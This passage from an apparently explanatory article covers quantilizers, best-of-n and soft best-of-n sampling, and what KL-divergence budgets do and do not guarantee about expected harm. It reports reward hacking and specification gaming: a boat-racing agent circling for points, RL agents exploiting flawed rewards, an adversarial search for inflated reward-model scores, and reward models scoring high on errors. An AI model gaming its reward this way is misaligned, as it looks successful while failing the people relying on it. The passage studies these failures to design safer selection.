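|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 1 in 368 | 3.08 | 368 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,000 |
| Exponential tilting, β = 3.44 | 3.44 | unlimited |

Tilting gets the highest average score by making extremely high-scoring outputs far more common than they are under the base distribution. These outputs remain rare, so they add little to the KL divergence, but they make the max-divergence infinite.

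Best-of-n comes close to this optimum if people only care how often the result beats a random draw from P. Its density ratio is n · t^(n−1), where t is the fraction of draws from P that score lower. This equals n · e^((n−1)·ln t), so for continuous scores best-of-n is exactly an exponential tilt of a different score, ln t, with β = n − 1. When t is near 1, ln t is almost the same as t − 1. Beirami and colleagues confirm in examples that best-of-n is nearly optimal for this goal. They also find that, at the same KL divergence, it beats drawing until an output passes a fixed threshold. The threshold method, which is equivalent to keeping a top fraction, gets higher scores for the same number of draws.

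Best-of-n can be far from optimal when the size of the score matters, because it uses only the ranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling et al., 2025) gives an example with three outputs that have probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Without selection, the average score is 0.086. Best-of-2 raises it to 0.145, with a divergence of 0.084 nats from the base distribution. Tilting with the same divergence raises it to 0.174. Much of the divergence under best-of-2 comes from raising the middle output's probability from 0.2 to 0.34, while tilting leaves that output at about 0.21 and puts more probability on the best one.

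### Selection as a cost

The same formula appears in a theory of decisions by people, animals or machines that lack the resources to consider every option. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, assume that narrowing down the possibilities uses resources. They also assume that the amount used depends only on the probability p of the possibilities that remain, adds up over successive steps, and is larger when p is smaller. Only positive multiples of −log p satisfy all three conditions. They compare this to compressing a gas, where the work needed to confine a molecule to a fraction p of its box is also proportional to −log p.

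One model of bounded rationality describes a decision-maker that starts with habits, P, and changes them to Q to gain utility. It maximizes expected utility minus KL(Q‖P)/β, and the solution is an exponential tilting of P. Each nat of divergence therefore reduces the objective by 1/β units of utility. When β is 0, the penalty prevents any change and the decision-maker follows its habits. When β is infinite, there is no penalty and it always picks the best option. A negative β describes a decision-maker that favours the worst options. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) instead treats computational resources as a fixed upper limit on the KL divergence, and this limit determines β.

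Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect β to the effort of a search. Their algorithm samples from the tilted distribution by drawing options from P one at a time and accepting each with probability e^(β(u(x) − u*)), where u* is the highest possible utility. An option with the highest utility is always accepted, and worse options are accepted less often as β rises. In a simulation with a million options, the number of options inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, with diminishing gains in utility. The size of the option set made no difference as long as the distribution of utilities kept the same shape.

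If some option reaches u*, the average number of draws this algorithm takes equals the largest density ratio, so the max-divergence is the logarithm of that average. Drawing plans until one falls in the top 1 in 1,000 likewise takes 1,000 draws on average.

These quantities describe one kind of search and, like bits of selection, don't measure computation in general. Ortega and colleagues say the theory has been slow to spread partly because of disagreement over how to interpret its mathematical quantities.

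### Soft best-of-n

Exponential tilting requires Z, an average over everything P might produce, which nobody can calculate for a language model. Soft best-of-n approximates tilting by drawing n outputs from P and picking one at random, with probability proportional to e^(β·u). When β is 0, this is a draw from P, and as β goes to infinity, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. If β is fixed, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as n grows.

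Verdun and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They bound KL(Q_β‖Q), where Q is now the soft best-of-n distribution, by ln(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of e^(β·u) under P divided by the square of its mean. V is also the chi-squared divergence of the tilted distribution from P, so stronger tilting takes more draws to approximate. With scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000 draws, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.01 nats for β up to 3.7. The guarantee becomes useless for very large β, where soft best-of-n behaves like ordinary best-of-n.

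Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the divergence from P itself. If scores lie between 0 and R, then

KL(Q‖P) ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−βR)) )

As β goes to infinity, the bound becomes ln n, which is looser than the ln n − (n − 1)/n for ordinary best-of-n. But the expression inside the logarithm also bounds every density ratio. An output's density ratio is largest when it has the highest score, R, and the other n − 1 draws all score 0. Its chance of being picked is then 1/(1 + (n − 1) · e^(−βR)), and it has n chances to be drawn.

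The bound therefore also covers the max-divergence, and for a fixed β it levels off as n grows. With R = 1 and β = 3, it is 4.30 bits for 1,000 draws and never exceeds 4.33 bits. When the scores are continuous, ordinary best-of-n has no such limit, and each doubling of n adds 1 bit to its max-divergence.

Aminian and colleagues also tested whether the softer choice helps when the score is unreliable. They generated answers with OLMo 2 1B, a small language model, chose among them with either a strong or a weak reward model, and had another language model judge the chosen answers. With the weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n gave worse answers when n was large, and a moderate β reduced this decline. In their analysis, ordinary best-of-n is the better choice only when the reward model makes no errors.

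## Quantilizers and their bound on expected harm

Keeping the top-scoring fraction of P also gives the simplest guarantee about harm. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor turned this method into a decision rule called the quantilizer, which draws one output at random from P restricted to its top-scoring fraction s. Taylor meant it to replace the maximizer, which always picks the highest-scoring output.

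The fraction s is a share of the probability under P, not of the number of options. Suppose the best plan has a probability of 0.6% under P and the second best 0.9%. A quantilizer with s = 1% samples from the top 1% of probability, which consists of the best plan's 0.6% and 0.4% from the second best. It therefore picks the best plan 60% of the time and the second best 40%. Splitting the second plan into a thousand near-copies that share its 0.9% would leave the best plan's chance at 60%.

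A quantilizer with s = 1 draws from P, and one with s very close to 0 picks the best output that P can produce. When P gives each action the probability that a person would take it, MIRI describes the quantilizer as something between a person and a maximizer.

Taylor's rule is a version of satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A well-known weakness of satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the job, since that would certainly produce a good enough result. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if it is rare under P. If P models a person who would hand a task to a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with s = 0.1 does so at most one time in 100,000.

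### The bound

Because keeping the top fraction s never raises a density ratio above 1/s, every output x satisfies

Q(x) ≤ P(x)/s

Multiplying both sides by the harm c(x), which is never negative, and adding up over all outputs gives

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/s) · Σ P(x) · c(x) = h/s

The proof uses nothing about c except that it is nonnegative, and nothing about how harm and score are related.

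In the running example, h is 1 in 10,000.

| Fraction of accepted plans kept | Bits | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 32 | 5 | 0.0032 |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.1024 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 105 |

At 10 bits, the chance of harm is at most about 10%. The bound reaches 1 at 13.3 bits, where 1/s is 10,000. Above that, as at 20 bits, it is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. Harm may still be unlikely, but the bound no longer shows that it is.

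If c measures the damage a plan does, instead of only whether the plan is harmful, the bound can still be informative when 1/s is large. For example, if plans drawn from P lose $1 on average through unforeseen side effects, the expected loss after 20 bits of selection is at most about $1 million, which is a useful limit if a bad plan could cost $1 billion.

The true chance of harm is often well below the bound. In the earlier bell-curve example, where harmful plans scored 2 points higher on average, keeping 1 plan in 730 made 1.2% of the kept plans harmful, while the bound allows 7.3%. The chance of harm reaches the bound if every harmful plan outscores every harmless one. The top 1 in 1,024 plans then includes all the harmful ones, which make up 1,024/10,000 of that group, or 10.24%, exactly what the bound allows. A tighter bound requires an assumption about how harm and score are related.

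Drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the top 10% lowers the score without improving the bound on expected harm, because both rules keep a tenth of P and so have the same bound of 10h. Dropping the very top helps only if there is some reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any selection rule whose expected harm is at most 1/s times the base-rate harm for every possible c. The bound covers every c because nobody knows which c is the real one.

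The proof has two steps. The first shows that any rule satisfying the limit must keep every density ratio at or below 1/s. Suppose a rule Q makes some output x* more than 1/s times as likely as P does, and choose a harm function that is 1 for x* and 0 for everything else. The expected harm is then P(x*) under P and Q(x*) under the rule. Since Q(x*) is more than P(x*)/s, the rule breaks the limit.

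The second step is to distribute the probability within this limit. A quantilizer gives the best output as much as the limit allows, P(x)/s, then does the same for the next best, and stops when the total reaches 1. This is optimal because any other allocation could be improved by moving some probability from a worse output to a better one. In the hospital example with s = 0.01, each of the 1,000 plans may have a probability of at most 0.1, so the ten best plans get 0.1 each.

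Best-of-1,000 and a quantilizer with s = 1/1,000 both have a maximum density ratio of 1,000, so each has expected harm of at most 1,000h. When scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's average score is 3.37, against 3.24 for best-of-1,000. The exponential tilting in the earlier comparison averaged 3.44, but its density ratio has no maximum, so no multiple of h bounds its expected harm for every harm function.

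Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that many systems choose the single action that maximizes a weighted sum of score and similarity to human behaviour. When the possible actions form a continuum, each action has zero probability under P, so always taking one action makes the density ratio infinite. The ratio then gives no finite bound on expected harm, even though the system stays close to human behaviour in an informal sense.

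### Is the base distribution safe enough?

The bound is h/s, so it is weak when h is large. Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Suppose every plan has remote side effects worth either +1,000 or −1,000, with equal probability, so they average zero. The harm c counts only the losses, so h is 500. With s = 0.1 the bound is 5,000, five times the largest possible loss. If the plans in the top tenth all have bad side effects, the quantilizer loses 1,000 every time, while drawing from P loses nothing on average.

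In Carey's model, the designer writes down an explicit reward, and the system's true performance is that reward plus a hidden one. The model assumes that the human demonstrations, which play the role of P, have an average hidden reward of at least −k, because teachers may forget to mention something but mostly get it right in their own behaviour. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden reward can be.

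If the hidden reward is never positive, k is the base-rate harm and the quantilizer has the best guarantee. If the hidden reward can be positive but has an upper limit, the quantilizer is still the best choice, but its guarantee is weaker. With k = 0.1 and s = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected hidden reward is at least −1 when hidden rewards can't be positive. When they can be as high as 1, the guarantee falls to −10, because good side effects in the other 90% of P can offset much worse ones in the top 10%.

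If losses are limited but gains are not, the best guarantee comes from one of the extremes: always taking the highest-scoring action or imitating the demonstrations. The quantilizer is exposed to the same maximum loss as the maximizer and scores lower. If neither gains nor losses are limited, only imitation is safe, because any other rule makes some actions more common and others rarer than they are under P. An enormous loss on an action the rule makes more common, offset by an enormous gain on one it makes rarer, can leave P's average unchanged while making the rule's average very bad.

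Which case applies depends on the task. A hospital's cost-cutting plan is unlikely to do enormous good by accident, so counting only the harms seems reasonable. That assumption is much less plausible for a system that acts in the world for years.

### Harm that several choices cause together

The bound assumes that each output has its own harm, c(x), which doesn't depend on other outputs. This assumption fails in a market crash, where one trader who sells everything does little damage but thousands who do so at once can do a great deal.

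Suppose 20 traders decide independently each day, and under P each sells everything with probability 5%. The market crashes only if all 20 sell, which happens under P about once in 10^26 days. Now replace each trader with a quantilizer that has s = 0.05, and suppose selling has the highest score that day. All 20 sell, and the crash is certain. Each quantilizer makes selling only 20 times as likely, which is within its own limit, but together they make the crash 20^20 times as likely.

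One reply is to treat the 20 decisions as a single output. Drawing from the top 5% of all combinations keeps the probability of a crash at no more than 20 times its base rate. This works if one organisation runs all 20 machines, but not if they belong to competitors who happen to use the same score. If each machine quantilizes separately, the bound for the group is 20^20 times the base rate, or 86 bits of selection, which is vacuous for almost any harm. The factors also multiply when one quantilizer makes a long series of choices.

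### Ranking the outputs

A quantilizer needs a ranking, and for many tasks people can't say which of two plans is better. The bound on expected harm holds even if the ranking is bad, though the quantilizer becomes less useful. With a random ranking, the quantilizer would behave like a draw from P. If someone deliberately ranked the most harmful outputs highest, the expected harm would still be at most h/s.

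A language model has too many possible outputs to rank them all, but ranking a sample is enough. Suppose we draw N outputs from P and pick one at random from the best k. A given output x turns up N · P(x) times on average, and each time it has at most a 1/k chance of being picked. Its probability of being picked is therefore at most (N/k) · P(x), which is the bound for a quantilizer with s = k/N. In the running example, drawing 10,240 accepted plans and picking one of the top ten at random keeps the chance of harm below 0.1024.

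The density ratio is at most N however someone chooses among N draws, as it is for best-of-n. This holds even if they can't rank the outputs consistently, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*Quantilization*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and a contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought regards training one as an open problem. Sampling avoids training, but it takes at least 1/s draws for every output used, so 20 bits of selection takes about a million draws. It also requires that the system generating the samples really follows P.

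Soft best-of-n has a similar guarantee because its density ratio is also bounded. In the earlier example with β = 3, the limit of 4.33 bits means that expected harm is at most about 20h, or 0.002 in the running example.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

In 2021, the forum user itaibn0 argued that a quantilizer is nearly the same as a perfect optimizer that can use only log₂(1/s) bits to specify its strategy. For example, a perfect optimizer limited to 10 bits can choose the best of about 1,000 strategies. itaibn0 claimed that it does about as well on any goal as a quantilizer with s = 1/1,024, give or take a fixed number of extra bits.

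Suppose that P favours strategies with short descriptions, giving each one with an n-bit description a probability of at least 2^−(n+a) for some constant a. A quantilizer with s = 2^−(n+a) then draws only strategies at least as good as the best n-bit one. Conversely, a pseudo-random number generator can produce a fixed list of strategies that look like draws from P. About one in 2ⁿ of them is in the top 2^−n, so the first such strategy usually appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Its position takes about n bits to write down, and the instruction "carry out entry number m" takes a few more. An optimizer limited to slightly more than n bits can therefore choose a strategy as good as one that a quantilizer with s = 2^−n would pick.

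From this, itaibn0 concluded that quantilizers are a failure, because people at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and weren't satisfied with that approach.

The argument shows that a quantilizer can be powerful. Twenty bits of selection are enough to single out one strategy in a million, and if short descriptions are likely under P, one of those strategies may be to run a dangerous program. Picking at random among the top strategies provides no safety by itself.

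But the comparison of scores does not extend to the bound on harm, because the first half of the argument assumes that P favours short descriptions, and nobody has claimed that such a P is safe. A dangerous program can be short, so h may be large. If P instead describes what a careful person would do, the same program may have a probability of one in a trillion, and a quantilizer with 20 bits would run it at most about one time in a million, but an optimizer with 20 bits could specify it directly. If the optimizer's bits could only select one of 2ⁿ fresh draws from P, the optimizer would be doing best-of-n sampling with 2ⁿ draws, and its expected harm would also be at most 2ⁿ · h.

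The extra bits also matter more for harm than for score, because each one doubles the bound on expected harm. If the two systems match only to within 10 bits, and the quantilizer's bound is 0.1024 as in the running example, the optimizer's bound could be 105.

### Early tests

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. One example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned many points but lost every race.

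"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" models an agent that moves between states and sees a reward in each, but in some states a corruption function replaces the true reward with a different one. The paper measures the agent's regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment. If the corruption is unrestricted, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every environment has a counterpart with the same visible rewards and the opposite true ones, so an agent that does well in one does badly in the other.

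Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states were corrupt, that the agent could reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards were common. An agent that maximizes the visible reward can still have almost the maximum regret, because it may settle permanently in a corrupt state. A Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize the true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

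Choosing at random among the high-reward states works better than maximizing reward if those states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones. Suppose that 1,000 states are at risk of corruption, ten of them are corrupt, and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more out of 1. In the worst case, a maximizer picks a corrupt state and gets almost no true reward. An agent that picks at random among the states with a visible reward of at least 0.9, and stays there, lands in a corrupt one at most about 9% of the time, so its average true reward is at least about 0.82. The base distribution here is uniform over states, and the assumption that corruption is rare makes it safe.

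Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simple games, each with a reward that only roughly matched the goal:

- In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the reward was how far to the right the car was. There were 901 demonstrations.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward was how far the robot leaned forward, though the goal was to keep moving without falling. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
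- In Video Pinball, the reward was the score in the game, but the designer didn't want players to trap the ball between two bumpers, which scores points indefinitely. There were 380 demonstrations.

Carey built quantilizers by ranking the demonstrations by the flawed reward and training a neural network to imitate the top-ranked fraction, which ranged from a half down to a hundredth. He compared them with imitating all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed reward, using five random seeds.

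In all three games, the reinforcement learning agents exploited the flaw and did badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers beat them. Keeping the top 1% was much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but larger fractions hardly helped, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilizing outperforms the baselines therefore holds in all three games only for the reinforcement learning agents.

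Video Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave a guarantee, since the hidden reward there could only be negative. The result doesn't contradict the bound, which limits hidden losses but doesn't ensure a better result than imitation. The bound also applies to the exact quantilizer, which Carey's networks could only approximate from a sample. The sample was small, since one per cent of 380 games is fewer than four, and a network that learns from so few games may lose more through poor imitation than it gains by copying better players.

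## What a KL budget guarantees about expected harm

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on a limit on every output's density ratio. Many training methods limit only the KL divergence, which is the average log of that ratio over Q's outputs. For example, developers who train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Even if this keeps KL(Q‖P) within a budget such as 10 bits, expected harm can rise far above the quantilizer's bound, and for some kinds of harm it has no limit.

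### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

For every number λ above 0,

E_Q[c] ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^(λ·c)] ) / λ

with the divergence in nats. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits the formula to Donsker and Varadhan, who published it in 1975. It is a change-of-measure inequality, which means that it bounds an average under Q in terms of P and a divergence between them. Where the quantilizer's bound uses h, this one uses the average of e^(λ·c) under P, which can be very large if P has even a small chance of producing an extremely harmful output.

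The proof uses the same identity that showed exponential tilting to be optimal, with harm in place of the score. If Q_λ is the tilted distribution, proportional to P(x) · e^(λ·c(x)), then

E_Q[c] − KL(Q‖P)/λ = ( ln E_P[e^(λ·c)] )/λ − KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ

Since KL(Q‖Q_λ) is never negative, leaving it out can only raise the right side, which gives the inequality, with equality when Q = Q_λ. For a given KL divergence, the most harmful process therefore tilts the base distribution toward harm in the same way that the best process tilts it toward score. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) solves the same problem for a bank that wants to know its largest expected loss if the true distribution of prices lies within a certain KL divergence of its estimate. Under fairly mild conditions, the tilted distribution is the worst case, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound with the best λ is exact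 and can't be improved without more information about Q.

### The probability of a harmful event

Let c be 1 for a harmful plan and 0 for a harmless one. The average of e^(λ·c) under P is then 1 − h + h·e^λ. In the running example, h is 1 in 10,000, and a budget of 10 bits is 6.93 nats. Every λ gives a valid bound, but some are much better than others:

| λ | Bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
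| 1 | 6.93 |
| 9.21 | 0.828 |
| 10.63 | 0.806 |
| 20 | 0.886 |

Choosing λ = ln(1/h), which is 9.21 here, makes h·e^λ equal to 1. The logarithm on the right is then just below ln 2, and the bound takes a simple form:

Q(harm) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln 2) / ln(1/h)

The best λ gives the exact limit, which we can also get from the data-processing inequality. Ignoring everything about a plan except whether it is harmful can't raise the divergence. If q is the chance of harm under Q, then

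q · ln(q/h) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL(Q‖P)

The left side is the binary KL divergence, the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities q and h. It grows as q rises above h, so the largest possible q uses the whole budget. For 10 bits, this largest q is about 0.81. A quantilizer that uses the same 10 bits causes harm with probability at most 0.1024.

To reach 0.81, a process would make every harmful plan about 8,060 times as likely as under P and every harmless one about 0.194 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 12.98 bits and −2.37 bits. The process picks a harmful plan 80.6% of the time, so their average under the process is 0.806 × 12.98 − 0.194 × 2.37 = 10 bits. The ratio for harmful plans can be well above 2¹⁰ because the harmless plans bring the average down to the budget.

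A safer base distribution helps only a little. With the same 10 bits, the chance of harm can reach 0.55 if h is one in a million and 0.37 if h is one in a billion. In the simple form, h appears only inside a logarithm, so making harm a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to the denominator.

These results also cover harm that comes in degrees. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove that the binary bound holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1. They draw a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 along with each output, and count the output as a "yes" if the number is no greater than c(x). The chance of a "yes" is then exactly the expected harm. The extra draw adds nothing to the divergence because it is the same under P and Q. If harm has a different maximum, we can divide by it. Suppose plans from P do $100 of unforeseen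 damage on average and no plan can do more than $1 million. The average is 1/10,000 of the maximum, so with a KL budget of 10 bits the expected damage is at most about $806,000.

### Pinsker's inequality and the sub-Gaussian form

The binary bound has no neat formula for q, so people often use a weaker inequality named after Mark Pinsker. With the divergence in nats,

|Q(harm) − h| ≤ √(KL(Q‖P)/2)

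The table compares the bounds for the running example.

| Budget (bits) | Exact limit on the chance of harm | (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/h) | Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0029 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.083 | 0.186 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.151 | 0.589 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.452 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.806 | 0.828 | 1.86 |

Pinsker's bound is vacuous above about 2 nats (2.9 bits), however rare the harm is. Even below that it is loose here, because the amount it adds to h doesn't shrink when h does. It is much tighter for common events. If 40% of plans from P run over budget and selection uses 0.1 bits, Pinsker's inequality limits the overruns to 58.6% of selected plans, and the exact limit is 58.5%. The simple form is loose at small KL budgets instead. Because of the ln 2, it never falls below 0.075 in the running example, even when the KL budget is 0.

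Pinsker's inequality is a special case of a bound for harms that rarely stray far from their average. A harm is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every λ,

ln E_P[e^(λ·(c − h))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

A bell curve with standard deviation σ satisfies this with equality. Putting the condition into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives E_Q[c] ≤ h + KL/λ + λσ²/2. The right side is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/σ, and then

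E_Q[c] ≤ h + σ · √(2·KL(Q‖P))

Any quantity between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so for such quantities the bound becomes Pinsker's inequality. The bound is exact for a normal distribution, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes this case among the few with a closed-form answer.

The sub-Gaussian form is useful when harm varies moderately around a known average. Suppose each plan adds some waiting time for patients, averaging 30 minutes under P, with σ = 5 minutes. At 10 bits of KL divergence from P, the average is at most 30 + 5 × 3.72 = 48.6 minutes.

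The formula is easy to misuse for rare events, because σ isn't always the standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation of c is 0.01. Using that as σ would limit the chance of harm to 0.037, but we already know it can reach 0.81. The smallest σ that satisfies the condition is about 0.23, which gives a correct but weak bound of 0.87.

Some harms have tails too thick to be sub-Gaussian but thin enough for the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to give a finite bound. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) bounds the change in the average using any known upper limit on the left side of the sub-Gaussian condition, even one that is not quadratic in λ. If damage under P follows an exponential distribution, a KL budget of 10 bits can multiply the average damage by up to about 10.3.

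### Harm with a heavy tail

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality is useful only if the average of e^(λ·c) under P is finite for some λ above 0. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) states the inequality with a condition of this kind. Heavy-tailed harms fail this condition because the probability of a harm exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−λt) for every positive λ. Stock returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution.

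Suppose that, for t of at least 1, harm exceeds t with probability 1/t². The average harm is 2. Harm above one million has probability 10⁻¹² and averages two million when it happens. Now let Q raise that probability to 10⁻⁵ and lower everything else slightly to compensate. The divergence is

10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · ln((1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.00015 nats

These rare cases add 10⁻⁵ × 2,000,000 = 20 to the expected harm, raising it from 2 to about 22. The divergence required is about 1/46,000 of a 10-bit budget.

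Moving further into the tail is even cheaper:

| Harm above | Probability under P | Probability under Q | KL (nats) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00015 | 22 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000002 | 22 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.00003 | 2,002 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000004 | 20,002 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for every heavy-tailed distribution P with a finite average, any target M and any positive number ε, some Q has an average above M and a KL divergence from P below ε. Their proof uses the same construction as the table, which raises the probability of exceeding t to a/t, where a is a constant. This adds at least about a to the average, because the values it makes more likely are all above t. The divergence is at most about (a/t) · ln(1/P(c > t)). With a heavy tail, ln(1/P(c > t)) grows more slowly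 than any positive multiple of t, so the divergence goes to 0 as t rises.

Breuer and Csiszár had proved essentially the same thing for financial losses eleven years earlier. If the average of e^(λ·loss) is infinite for every positive λ, then the worst expected loss is infinite at every positive KL budget. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, show that this affects commonly used models, including the lognormal distribution, so that even a tiny budget around them allows alternatives with an infinite average.

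Even a very small KL budget can allow infinite expected harm. Suppose harm exceeds t with probability 1/t² under P and 1/t under another distribution, R, for t ≥ 1. Expected harm under R is infinite, but R's KL divergence from P is only 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats. If Q draws from R one time in 1,000 and from P the rest of the time, its divergence from P is at most about 0.0003 nats, and its expected harm is still infinite.

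Real harm may have an upper limit, but a very high limit offers little protection. If no plan can do more than 10¹² units of harm, the expected harm after selection must be finite, but 0.00015 nats of KL divergence is enough to raise it from 2 to about 3.5 million.

A KL budget still bounds the probability of any particular event. With a budget of 10 bits, the chance of harm above one million can rise from 10⁻¹² to at most about 0.27. With 0.00015 nats, it can rise to at most about 10⁻⁵. Because KL divergence limits the probability of harmful events much better than it limits average harm, it is better to define a few harmful events and bound their probabilities when harm may be heavy-tailed. Other divergences that give more weight to large density ratios can bound average harm better.

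### When the reward has a heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about reward rather than harm. They write the reward U as V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. If X has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to P. If V has a light tail, staying close to P also keeps the average of V close to its starting value, so the model earns an enormous reward without becoming more useful. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though in their theorem the model only fails to improve. The model would be dangerous if the outputs with the largest errors were also harmful.

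Applying this to language models requires showing that a model can produce the required distribution of answers even though it chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model can produce any target distribution over complete answers by choosing each token with the probability that it comes next in an answer from that distribution, given the text so far. These probabilities multiply to give exactly the target, and the divergences at each step add up to the divergence between the distributions of complete answers.

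The result is much better when V and X both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V and X are also independent under P and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty approaches zero. This happens because exponential tilting multiplies probabilities by e^(λ·U), which is e^(λ·V) times e^(λ·X). Since V and X are independent, V changes for a given λ exactly as if the score contained no error. If both follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, a budget of 10 bits raises the average V by 2.63, compared with 3.72 if the reward were perfect. The gain is smaller only because part of the budget goes to raising X.

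Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They show that a weaker, seemingly reasonable assumption, that the error averages zero for every value of V, isn't enough. In their counterexample, V follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from large errors, which occur only when V is mediocre. They say that the average V approaches 0 as the required reward rises. The limit should be 1, because among outputs with V between −1 and 1, those with higher V need a slightly smaller error to reach the same reward. With either limit, the average V stops improving as the required reward keeps rising.

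Dependence between the goal and the error can also make V fall when all the variables are normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi calculate that, under strong selection, each point gained on the measure changes the goal by (a + r)/(a + b + 2r) points, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and r is their covariance. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this ratio positive, but without that assumption it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and r = −1.5, each point gained on the measure lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. In that case, a light tail guarantees only that the loss is finite for a given KL budget.

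Clipping the reward to a limited range removes its heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues recommend light-tailed or bounded rewards where they are appropriate. But clipping can introduce an error, because a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits can get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping also does not limit c, which depends on what an output does in the world.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

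Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. The smaller was an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger was Starling 7B-alpha. They gave the models 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each. They also gave Starling 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's rewards for Llama's text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a slightly thicker upper tail than a normal distribution, though a statistical estimate was consistent with a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the test on Llama's text, since nobody would use random tokens as a base distribution.

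These samples can't rule out a dangerous tail, because they contain few extreme values. Suppose one answer in a million exploits a flaw, and the rewards for such answers are heavy-tailed. About 98% of samples of 16,000 would contain no such answer, and their rewards would look like a bell curve. The theorem depends on events even rarer than that. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has only finitely many possible rewards, so its tail can't be heavy in the mathematical sense. The practical risk depends on whether very large rewards exist and how improbable they are under P.

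Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, using an automated method that people had developed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found had a reward of 2.2377, compared with an average of 0.3329 for Llama's ordinary answers. Llama would produce this sequence with a probability of only about e^(−1,339.7). Consider a model that copies Llama 99% of the time and outputs the adversarial sequence the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama is about

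0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats

The paper gives the same total, although its formula has a minus sign before 1,339.7. Its figure for the gain in reward, 0.0257, doesn't match the two rewards it lists. They differ by 1.90, and 1% of that is 0.019. The printed figure is 1% of the sum of the rewards, so perhaps Llama's average was −0.3329 and the minus sign was left out.

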